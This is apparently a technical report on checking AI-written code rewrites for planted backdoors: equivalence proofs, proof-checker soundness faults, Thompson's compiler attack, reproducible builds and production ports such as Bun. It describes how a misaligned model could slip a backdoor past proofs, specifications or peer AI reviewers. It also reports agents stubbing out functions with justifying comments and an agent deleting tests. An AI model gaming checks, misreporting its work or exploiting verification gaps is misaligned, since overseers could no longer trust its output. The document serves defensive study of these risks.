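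The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for every line of C. CompCert's has about eight for every line of the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Experts wrote both proofs, and at seL4's rate one person would cover about 435 lines of C a year, which was too slow for rewriting projects.

### The distance to a production codebase

Intel's translation of libgit2 started from about 112,000 lines of C. If someone could cut that program into pieces like those in R2C2's benchmark, and the proofs went as well as they did there, they would cost about $25,000 and produce around 370 false counterexamples for people to review. Neither figure is prohibitive, but both would almost certainly be higher in practice, because the pieces of a real program depend on one another in ways that most of the benchmark's programs do not.

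Concurrency is the largest omission. In a concurrent program, several threads run at once and can change the same data. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a flaw may appear in only one of them. R2C2's models of library functions cover memory, text, arithmetic and files, but not threads. Heimdall checks whether a translation has lost the instructions that keep simultaneous updates from colliding, but it only compares how many each program contains. Dasu and colleagues call this a coarse heuristic.

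Unsafe Rust also makes these proofs harder. R2C2 simplifies some values that a program has not yet set, which is sound only if the Rust code is safe. Other proof tools can fail on unsafe code. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes an attempt to prove properties of Binder, a part of Linux that passes messages between programs. The tool that converts Rust for the proof assistant Lean produced no output for the core of Binder's message parser, because the code reads the same memory as several types. The engineers replaced the data type that allows this with an array of 40 bytes, and added checks that every position and size matches the real kernel's. The proof is therefore about a remodelled program, and its value depends on those checks.

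Deliberate redesign limits what anyone can prove equivalent. R2C2 tolerates many changes inside a function, because it compares inputs and results and lets the agent choose how to get from one to the other. But it needs a pair of functions that take and return corresponding data. If a rewrite splits one public function into three, or reports errors in a new way, no such pair exists until somebody specifies how the new interface relates to the old one.

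The restrictions on inputs may matter most for security. Kim and colleagues chose by hand which inputs each program should accept, using a short menu of conditions such as "only positive numbers" or "only lower-case letters". For any other input, the theorem is automatically true, even if the two programs behave differently. This is reasonable if the rest of the software never sends such an input. But an attacker will send any input that the surrounding code lets through, so someone also has to show that this code enforces each restriction.

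### Whether cheaper proofs will close the distance

A proof checker rejects invalid proofs no matter who or what wrote them, so AI can do the work that made older proofs so expensive. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects this to bring formal verification into ordinary software development, and would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

Proofs about real software have already become much larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in work with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, each of which feeds arbitrary data to one entry point. The team converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input below 64 megabytes can make the program crash. OpenNET's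 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that code exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. These proofs don't show that old and new code agree. A login program that admits anyone who types a secret phrase also exits normally, so it would pass. But getting from these proofs to proofs of equivalence may be easier than it looks. A differential fuzzing harness can treat any disagreement between two programs as a failed assertion, and proving that this assertion never fails would prove that the programs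 agree on the inputs covered. According to OpenNET, Claude has also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression method zlib follows its published standard, which is a claim about correct results as well as the absence of crashes.

The Anthropic proofs concern a mathematical model of RISC-V, a comparatively simple processor design. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program, including its built-in standard C library. Two companies produced the proof using AI models guided by experts, and they aim to develop a method that others can reuse.

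There is less evidence on labour. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about blockchain transaction fees that took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less help with Rocq. The company guesses that agents could now do over 95% of the work and cut the time to under one week, but it has not repeated the proof.

Stronger models do not necessarily make proofs cheaper. Kim and colleagues had four models write proofs for 21 of their translations, including seven that had taken GPT-6.1 Sol at least 140 minutes. On those seven, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 137 minutes and $61 per proof, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 193 minutes and $27. GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest price per word, but it was the slowest model, cost more than GPT-6.1 Sol, and ran out of time on one program.

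More money alone may not fix Heimdall's failures. The tool analyses each program in one piece, and the number of paths can grow so quickly that a few hundred lines are too many. Dasu and colleagues propose proving one function at a time and combining the results, which requires someone to state what each function assumes about the others. R2C2 similarly depends on descriptions of library functions. It has 25 for C and 49 for Rust, but a large program calls many more, and someone must describe each of them correctly.

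Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs take less effort, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and building a faithful model of the program. For a rewrite, deciding what to prove is hard mainly where the new program is supposed to differ from the old one.

A project could meanwhile prove the functions where a backdoor would do the most harm, such as password and signature checks, and test the rest. Many of these security checks take input and return a result without using files or threads, which suits current tools. The project would still have to show that the finished program uses the proved function. In the TRACTOR translation whose wrapper never called the safe function, a proof about that function would not have applied to the code the program ran.

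## What the checks themselves depend on: specifications, proof checkers, compilers and builds

A project that demands a proof with every rewrite must still trust the proof checker, the statement that the proof establishes, and the compiler that turns the checked code into an executable, even though it does not have to trust the model that wrote the code. These make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for people to be right about what a passed check shows. An error in the trusted base can let a backdoor through even when the proof looks flawless, and the suspect model may have written part of that base.

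### What a user of R2C2 has to trust

Kim and colleagues list the parts of the trusted base of their tool R2C2. The right-hand column of the table shows what an error in each part could cause.

| Part | What an error in it could do |
|---|---|
| The kernel of Rocq, which checks each proof step | Let a false theorem through |
| The definitions of behaviour and refinement | Make the theorem mean something weaker than "the new code does only what the old code allowed" |
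| The parser that turns compiled code into Rocq definitions | Make the proof about a different program |
| The mathematical model of LLVM IR, including its memory | Make the programs behave differently in the proof than on a computer |
| The models of 103 library functions and built-in operations | Hide a difference between what the C and Rust programs really do |

The proofs also assume eight axioms, which are statements that Rocq accepts without proof. All eight come from existing libraries that R2C2 builds on.

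The models of Rust library functions must allow everything the real library might do, or the proof will not cover some behaviour of the new program. The models of C library functions must allow only what the real library might do, or a Rust program could be proved correct despite doing something the C library never would. Kim and colleagues proved their short descriptions of C functions against fuller models of the same functions, but they have no such proof for their descriptions of Rust functions.

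Compilers are a further assumption. The conclusion people want is that the finished Rust program does only what the C source allows, and it takes three links to get there. Writing A ⊑ B for "A refines B", they are:

finished Rust program ⊑ LLVM IR from Rust ⊑ LLVM IR from C ⊑ C source

R2C2 proves the middle link. The outer two hold only if the compilers work correctly.

The input limits that a person chooses and the AI agent's matching of C arguments to Rust ones also belong in the trusted base, but the published list leaves them out.

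R2C2's developers prepared most of this once, for all translations, so it is practical for people to read it closely. But a project in a hurry may have a model write the extra library descriptions a large program needs. A misaligned model could then write descriptions that make a false claim of equivalence provable, even if Rocq has no faults. Someone other than that model should write the parts in the table, or at least review them carefully.

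### Proofs of the wrong statement

If a specification of sorting requires only that the result be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. R2C2's description of sorting also requires the result to be a rearrangement of the input, which rules that function out. The omission is easy to see in this example, but a similar one may not be obvious in a specification that runs to hundreds of lines.

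A rewrite is less exposed to this problem if the original program serves as the specification, but some AI-written replacements come with proofs of other properties. The best-known case is a 2026 version of zlib, a widely used compression library, written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. According to ClawdBytes' *When AI Writes the Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Kim Morrison had Claude convert the library with minimal human guidance. The result passed zlib's existing tests, and Lean checked a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original data at every compression level, provided the data is smaller than one gigabyte.

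This theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged. It also does not limit what the decompressor may do with a file that the compressor would never produce, and attackers can send such files. The library does not rely on this theorem alone, since it has other proofs that cover the compression format and its checksums, among other things. Still, users learn little from the word "verified" without a list of the theorems.

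kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The tester removed the proofs and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know that anyone had verified the code, and gave the agent fuzzers and other bug-finding tools. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program about 105.8 million times in 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the library's own code, which is a remarkable result for software that handles compressed files. They did find two faults elsewhere:

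- A 156-byte archive that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The fault was in the part that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything.
- A memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs, affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The proofs simply assume that the runtime works.

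kirancodes.me compares this with CompCert, where Yang and colleagues' random programs exposed bugs in the unproved front end but none in the proved optimisations. In both cases the proofs held up, and the errors were in parts they didn't cover. For someone planting a backdoor those parts would be the obvious place to look, so a project should know exactly which they are.

Specifications can be wrong as well as incomplete. Symbolic Software (2026) examined libcrux, a cryptographic library with formally verified parts, and found an error in the specification behind the proofs for its fast version of ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. Because of the error, some axioms assumed in those proofs were false, so the proofs guaranteed nothing. The review also found two places where the running code violated the published standard, which the developers have fixed.

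Sometimes a proof is valid but is described as proving more than it does. The Ethereum Foundation looked at a claim that formal verification had established the "correctness" of certain instructions in SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran properly. It concluded that "soundness" would have been more accurate. Roughly, soundness means that the system will not accept a wrong result, though it might still reject a right one.

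A proof may also be about a stand-in for the real program, as with Linux's Binder. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes another case, in which engineers rewrote the mathematical core of a function from the cryptographic library Plonky3 in simpler Rust before verifying it. Relying on that proof for the production code means accepting that the two versions are equivalent, which is the same kind of claim that a rewrite raises.

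A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 forum post, suggests avoiding this gap by writing the software in the proof language, which leaves only the compiler between the proof and the program. The Lean zlib was written this way, though it turned out to depend on its runtime too. SampCert, a library that generates the random noise used to protect personal data, takes a different approach, described in a talk published by Lean (2026). Amazon's cloud service has deployed the library, whose code reaches production through a custom extractor, so users have to trust the extractor instead of Lean's compiler.

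### Gaps, added axioms and faults in proof checkers

Lean and Rocq both keep the trusted part of proof checking small. Much of each system consists of tactics, programs that help construct a proof, while a separate kernel checks the finished proof. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a discussion on Rocq's forum, one participant explains that bugs in tactics are tolerable because the kernel will reject any bad proofs they produce. The exception is a tactic that corrupts the computer's memory, since no guarantee holds after that.

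An author can get a worthless theorem past a correct proof-checking kernel by leaving a gap in the proof with a marker for unfinished work, or by adding an axiom that assumes what needed proving. Both systems can list the assumptions behind a theorem, which normally reveals either trick.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list of assumptions matters. The company got Lean to accept a proof of the theorem a few lines long, whereas Anthropic's real formalisation takes 13 million lines. The short proof relied on a function that extracts part of a text. If the requested position was extremely far past the end, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled function returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so the company could prove that an empty text equals a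 non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction. The kernel worked correctly, and the list of assumptions showed an extra axiom that trusts the compiler. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch five days after it.

The kernels have had faults too. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make the kernel accept any theorem. Such a program could already cheat in more direct ways, and the fault did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be deceptive.

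On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The proof had no gaps, but it exploited an error in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

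A second, independently written checker called nanoda did not have this error. But according to Lean's release notes, a single proof could exploit both the kernel's error and an unrelated one in nanoda at once, and Kumar demonstrated this. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

Lean's August release notes list five confirmed soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator. In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used internal models to find three more ways to prove a falsehood. Nanoda rejected the proofs that exploited one of them but accepted the proof that exploited another. The developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected that proof. The remaining fault was in the runtime, and exploiting it required at least 18 gigabytes of free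 memory. Lean's September release fixed all three faults. It also requires a newer version of an arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could cause unsound results in Lean.

Having different authors did not guarantee that the checkers would have different mistakes, and the same was true of the programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote. Several checkers are still better than one, particularly if they share no code.

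Rocq (2025) fixed an error in version 9.1 that could lead to contradictions. The error was in the guard checker, which ensures that recursive definitions terminate, because circular reasoning could otherwise pass as proof. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) records another fault in the guard checker, published in August 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), published the same day, describes a third fault, involving a setting that turns off one of the kernel's consistency rules. A section of a proof file can turn the rule off temporarily, but part of the kernel keeps it off after the section ends, even though the setting shows the rule as on.

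According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, the usual precaution of inspecting Rocq's list of assumptions does not expose that last fault, because the list shows nothing unusual for the bad proof, and no fix was available. A check for added axioms, such as R2C2's, would not reveal it either. Re-checking with separate software, the natural response, can also fail. Rocq's own list of critical bugs, in Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, includes one that both the kernel and the separate checker missed.

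Lean's developers note that the September faults needed deliberately constructed input and don't matter to people checking their own work. If an honest model makes an ordinary mistake, the checker will almost certainly reject its proof. A misaligned model, however, might look for such faults, and AI helped find most of the ones in Lean. The same searches also get the faults repaired, often within hours. Proofs are easy to store, so a project can run all its old ones through each repaired checker, and through several checkers at once, without trusting or consulting the model again.

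### Thompson's compiler

A proof about source code doesn't help if the compiler adds a backdoor afterwards. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described this problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so building a new version requires an executable copy of an old one. Thompson described an executable compiler with two hidden behaviours: it added a backdoor when it compiled the login program, and it put both behaviours into the new executable when it compiled a clean copy of its own source.

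Nobody could then find the backdoor by reading source code, because neither the login program's source nor the compiler's contained it. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source would not remove it either. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust a program they did not write themselves, however closely they study its source.

The Rust compiler is mostly written in Rust, so the problem applies to it. The problem would also arise in Redwood Research's scenario, in which misaligned models rewrite an AI company's infrastructure, if the rewrite included the compilers.

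### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and developed it in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. It tests whether an executable compiler really matches its source code, with the help of a second compiler. In the simplest case, the suspected compiler compiles its own source:

1. Compile the source with the suspected compiler. The result should be identical to the suspected compiler, byte for byte, which shows that the build is repeatable.
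2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. The result, X, will have different bytes, because the two compilers generate different machine code, but X should behave as the source prescribes.
3. Compile the same source again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with the suspected compiler, byte for byte.

If the suspected compiler has no hidden behaviours, it and X are two versions of the same program and must produce the same output from the same source, so Y will be identical to the suspected compiler. If the suspected compiler does have hidden behaviours, X does not, because the second compiler built X from the clean source and nothing would cause it to add them. Y will then be clean too, and the comparison in step 4 will show a difference.

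The second compiler may produce slow code and even contain bugs or backdoors, as long as none of them affects how it compiles this particular source. The suspected compiler must give the same output every time, and its source must not depend on anything the language leaves unspecified. The computer and software used to run the test must also be trustworthy. If any of these assumptions fails, an untampered compiler may fail the test, so a difference is a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and applied it to GCC, a large C compiler. The method also detected a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted to test it.

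AI could reduce the work this method takes, since a model can write the second compiler. But if the same misaligned model worked on both compilers, both might contain the same hidden behaviour. A compiler written before models could write code would be safer, if it can compile the source. A match also shows only that the executable corresponds to its source. If a model planted a backdoor in the compiler's source, the executable will contain it and still pass the check.

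Proofs about machine code, like those for seL4 and Anthropic's 123 libraries, do not require trusting the compiler, but they still rely on a mathematical model of the processor.

### Reproducible builds

Most people install executables that someone else compiled. Even if the source is clean, somebody who controls the machine that builds the executable can change what users receive. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can recreate the executable bit for bit. Other people can then rebuild a published program on their own machines and compare the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to compromise all of those machines in the same way.

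Most failures to reproduce a build have mundane causes. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps first, then the paths of build folders. These differences make it harder to notice a difference that matters.

Debian, a large free operating system that many others are based on, now partly enforces reproducibility. In May 2026, the Debian Release Team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that its software would hold back new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible. According to Holger Levsen, who has worked on the effort since 2014, the team can let a package through on request and does not yet remove older packages that aren't reproducible.

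Levsen's figures come from a service that rebuilds the packages Debian distributes and compares them with the originals. In May 2026, 97.2% of the next release's packages for ordinary PCs and servers matched, with 512 source packages still failing. Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, reports 95.4% for the same release from a separate service that varies the build conditions to find causes of failure. The match rate for security updates to the current release was lower, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages were responsible. Anyone worried about backdoors would want security updates to have one of the highest match rates.

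Progress in other projects is uneven. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in June that two thirds of the Android apps in the IzzyOnDroid collection were reproducible. In April, it described a system for monitoring reproducibility in the Linux distribution NixOS without relying on one central party, and new support for verification in openSUSE's build service. Independent rebuilds matter because a rebuild is only as trustworthy as the person running it. Levsen encourages others to run their own rebuilding services instead of trusting his.

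For an AI rewrite, a successful independent rebuild shows that the executable comes from the source that people tested or proved things about. Levsen points out that insecure software remains insecure when it is built reproducibly. The xz backdoor was in the published source package, so a faithful rebuild would have contained it. Rebuilding also doesn't solve Thompson's problem, because everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted program. But reproducibility does make Wheeler's test practical, because the test works only if building the compiler gives identical results every time.

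## What happened in rewrites that went into production

By December 2026, several companies were running large AI rewrites in products that many people use every day, and their published accounts describe few serious problems. Nobody could read all the new code in the largest projects, so the developers relied mostly on tests and on reviews by other AI agents. We can learn a good deal from the results about how many honest mistakes such checks miss, but much less about how many planted flaws they miss, because no project designed its checks on the assumption that the model writing the code might be dishonest.

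### Bun: a million lines in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for testing, packaging and installing them. Its command-line program gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes having a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 port all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in May 2026.

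Memory errors were the reason for the rewrite. Bun's team already checked memory use on every change and ran fuzzers around the clock, but they still had to fix crashes and leaks in each release, many of them caused by code the Rust compiler would have rejected. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it by hand, with all other work on hold, so the realistic alternative to an AI rewrite was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time. To limit the risk, he asked for a close copy with the same structure and left improvements for later.

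He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, about 64 copies of Claude at a time worked through all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, two more reviewed the result, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the translator's reasoning, and they were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

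At first none of the output worked. Agents divided about 16,000 compiler errors among themselves and fixed them, then did the same with the crashes and failing tests. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty stubs and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

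The reviewers caught bugs in the new code. In one case, the Rust code called a C library to close a connection and immediately freed the connection's memory, but the library doesn't close the connection until a moment after the call. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because the Rust compiler cannot check what a C library does with memory it receives.

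Bun's test suite suited the job unusually well because its tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and could run on the old and new versions without translation. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 assertions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked by hand that they were running. That was a sensible precaution, given that an agent in Wang and colleagues' experiments deleted 21 tests.

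One test failed because the Rust version of Bun was better than the original. The test used a settings file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another and would pass only if Bun returned an error. The Rust version used less memory at each level, so it read the file successfully. Both improvements and mistakes can make a test fail, so somebody has to decide which one caused the failure.

The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. That is about 15 times what Intel's team paid per line for its libgit2 translation, but Intel's first version did not work, and Bun's price includes reviews and repairs. As Willison (2026) notes, Sumner works at Anthropic and did not have to pay. He also has an interest in the model's success, but he discloses this at the start and describes several embarrassing mistakes in detail.

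The port added 1,009,272 lines to the project. A person would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, to read them all in eleven days. Sumner read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig, and otherwise checked that the review agents were catching discrepancies.

Sumner kept translators and reviewers separate because whoever writes code wants it accepted. This works well against an honest writer's bias but much less well against a misaligned model, since all the copies might have the same hidden aim. He describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model, the same class as the Mythos 5 that attacked an open-source project in AISI's tests two months later. Nothing suggests that Fable 5 planted anything in Bun, but Fable 5's developers let it rewrite software their own products run on before they had discovered how Mythos 5 could behave.

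### What Bun's tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of them fixed. Most came from code that looks almost the same in both languages but does different things. The clearest example involves an assertion, here meaning a line inside the program that checks something the programmer expects to be true. In simplified form, the two versions were:

- Zig: `assert(add_file(f) == expected)`
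- Rust: `debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)`

The function in the brackets adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to refresh a web page while a programmer is editing it, and returns the file's position in that list. The assertion then compares this position with the expected one.

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument, which adds the file. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler replaces with other code. It becomes the check in a debug build, but in a release build, the kind that users get, the compiler removes the whole line, including the call that adds the file.

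| Build | Zig version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | Adds the file | Adds the file |
| Release | Adds the file | Does nothing |

As a result, page refreshing broke in some projects that use React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, but only in release builds. The test suite missed this, so either no test covered the case or the tests that covered it ran on a debug build. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would have seen nearly identical code.

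Sumner describes three more of the regressions:

| What the Zig version did | What the Rust version did | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a stray last byte in text that uses two bytes per character | Stopped with an error | Bun crashed when reading such text |
| Had room for about 8.4 million stored file names | Had room for 270,272 | Bun crashed on very large projects |
| Processed colour codes before inserting a package name | Processed them afterwards | An extra letter appeared after the name |

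The second of these best shows how far the checks reached. The translator had set a table's size to a temporary number and left a comment that a later phase should replace it, but nobody did. The line had two reviewers and the program had more than a million assertions, yet the mistake appeared only when real projects stored more than 270,272 names. A deliberately hidden flaw could probably get through the same checks, since a labelled placeholder did.

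The same mistake exposed an off-by-one error that the port had copied from the Zig code for handling a full table. Bun's team had compiled the Zig version for macOS and Linux without bounds checks, so it could have written past the end of the table. The Rust version stopped instead, which is bad for the user but far better for security.

After eight weeks, the port had 19 known regressions. For most of that time it was available only as a test version, although Claude Code had used it since 17 June and, according to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed. He also lists 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version but not in the new one. Later work fixed some of them, but the port probably left Bun with fewer ordinary bugs than before.

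After the merge, Bun went through 11 rounds of review by Claude Code Security, Anthropic's AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, and the team dealt with what it found. The team also began continuously fuzzing every parser in Bun. A hundred billion runs had led to about 15 fixes, which Claude proposed and people reviewed. Parsers are a good place to start because attackers can often choose what a program reads. But the new fuzzing doesn't cover much of the rest of Bun, including its encryption and network code, and Anthropic developed both the model that wrote the code and the model behind the security reviews.

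### The dispute over Bun's unsafe code

Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* calls the port "notorious" and quotes an expert who described the result as "unidiomatic, Zig-like code". It also points to around 13,000 unsafe blocks that somebody will presumably have to check or clean up. On this view, translating a program to Rust is easy compared with redesigning it so that the compiler can enforce memory safety, and AI translation doesn't speed up the redesign much.

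Sumner's own count is consistent with the figure, but his details make it less alarming. The word "unsafe" appears about 13,000 times, and the code it marks takes up roughly 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust. In 78% of cases the unsafe block is a single line, such as a call into a C library. He expects the number to fall as the team rewrites more of the code in natural Rust, but to stay higher than in most Rust projects because Bun has large C and C++ components. Zig has no such marker, so reviewers could not search the old code for its dangerous parts.

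The resemblance to Zig was deliberate, and it helps anyone who distrusts the translator. If each function in the new program corresponds to one in the old, a person can compare them, and so could a tool like R2C2 if someone built one for Zig. A more elegant redesign would have made this harder. But the new code still needs cleanup, and each round of it is another rewrite that needs its own comparison. The Zig version also becomes a worse reference as the team fixes bugs and adds features to the new program.

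Who will be able to do that work also matters. Sumner's rule was to correct the instructions and have Claude produce the code again instead of repairing it by hand, which requires access to a capable model. Gergely recalls in *The Pulse* that US export controls made Fable unavailable for a time. Bun's engineers are in a fairly good position if they lose access, since anyone who understood the Zig code can also follow the Rust. A team that accepted a complete redesign might lose access to the model and be left with security-critical code that none of its engineers understand.

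### Building a reference when the tests are poor

Few projects have a test suite as large as Bun's, or one that works whatever language the code is written in. Anthropic's guide to large migrations describes another approach. Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs team, used hundreds of agents to port an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He ran the whole migration three times, improved the instructions after each of the first two runs, and kept only the third version.

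Instead of a test suite, Krieger had Claude write a short script that ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and compared the output. He counted any change in behaviour as a bug. A separate agent worked on each failing task until the two versions matched. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what broke. This turned up small annoyances that nobody would have thought to include in a list of tasks.

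Seven tasks are very few for a program of that size, and the agents could see all of them. The overnight tests covered more, but Claude chose them. This approach is reasonable for an internal tool written by an honest model, but it would be a poor way to check security-critical code from a possibly misaligned one, because the model would choose which of its own behaviours to test.

Anthropic's best advice is to check a test suite before relying on it, by running it first on the original program, where every test should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, where at least one should fail. The second run catches tests that pass whatever the program does, like the assertion-free tests that Dehghan and colleagues refused to count. This check takes little effort, and if a person breaks the code, it does not depend on the translator's honesty. However, it only shows that the tests catch the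 kinds of damage that were tried. Tests that detect a missing function may still miss a function that goes wrong on one rare input.

Other advice in the guide suits accidental errors better than sabotage. It tells engineers to look for patterns and leave individual failures to the agents, and to add a rule and regenerate the affected files when the same mistake keeps appearing. This efficiently removes mistakes that a model makes repeatedly, but a backdoor has to appear only once and would not form a pattern.

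The Ladybird project, which is building a new web browser, applied a much stricter comparison in February 2026. Its founder, Andreas Kling, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to port the front end of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The front end reads a JavaScript program and turns it into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. The port of about 25,000 lines took around two weeks. Kling chose what to translate and in what order, directed the work with hundreds of small prompts, and afterwards had several different models look for mistakes.

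Kling required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. Over 50,000 official JavaScript conformance tests and about 12,000 of Ladybird's own showed no regressions. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script on every page.

Comparing bytecode is a much stricter test than comparing final results. If a test script adds two numbers and both front ends lead to the right answer, we know only that they agree on those two numbers. If they produce the same bytecode, the script will behave the same for any numbers, because the same engine runs the same instructions. But the comparison covers only the scripts tested, so a front end that treated one untested script differently would still pass. Requiring identical bytecode also made the Rust code's style worse, because it had to copy some arbitrary choices in the C++ code.

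Google used differential fuzzing for its AI-assisted rewrite of giflib. This method suits an image library, which takes a file and returns a picture, because a harness can feed the same bytes to both versions and compare the results exactly. A fuzzer can also try far more malformed files than any collection of real images contains. These are the kind of files an attacker would send, but the C version's output can't serve as a reference for any that trigger its own memory errors.

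### Replacing a product while people are using it

GitHub's Copilot runtime lets an AI coding assistant hold a session, use tools and call a model. It is part of GitHub's command-line assistant and of the Copilot features in several Microsoft products. Toub (2026) ported it from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust and describes the work in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. He thinks the port would have been unaffordable before agents existed. Agents wrote most of the code in about 14 and a half weeks, for roughly $120,000.

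Unlike Sumner, Toub replaced the program piece by piece. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the finished Rust parts and the remaining TypeScript called each other through a standard interface, and GitHub kept shipping releases throughout. GitHub merged the port as 128 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), with automated tests and human review. In a staged rewrite, users try each part soon after it is finished, and a new fault is easier to trace to a recent change.

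The pull requests in GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime to Rust were large, averaging about 6,250 lines each out of 800,000 in total. GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. He also points out that no human read all of the Rust. At 400 lines an hour, reading it would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

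Microsoft's Copilot Cowork team has gone further in letting agents review one another. Cowork carries out office tasks for users, and the team moved its runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Brekelmans (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, reports that nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the product on 21 October. Each engineer merged about 135, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day.

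Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change. The engineers looked mainly at high-risk changes, at effects on the live service, and at cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. This is a sensible use of the engineers' limited time if the agents make independent mistakes. If the model is misaligned, though, the reviewers might agree with the writer on the changes that most need human review. The limits on what agents may do are a stronger protection because they do not depend on the agents' judgement. Agents at Cowork could propose changes but could not decide what was allowed.

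Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps reach Claude through the Messages API. Traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and Anthropic wanted to use less processor time on each request. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first Rust version of the core code in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) adds that testing and human review then took months. The finished version uses about 70% less processor time per request.

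The delay happened because the existing tests did not cover everything customers relied on. A program in use for years has undocumented quirks that some customers' software will depend on. Anthropic therefore used the old Python service as the reference, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences between the two versions.

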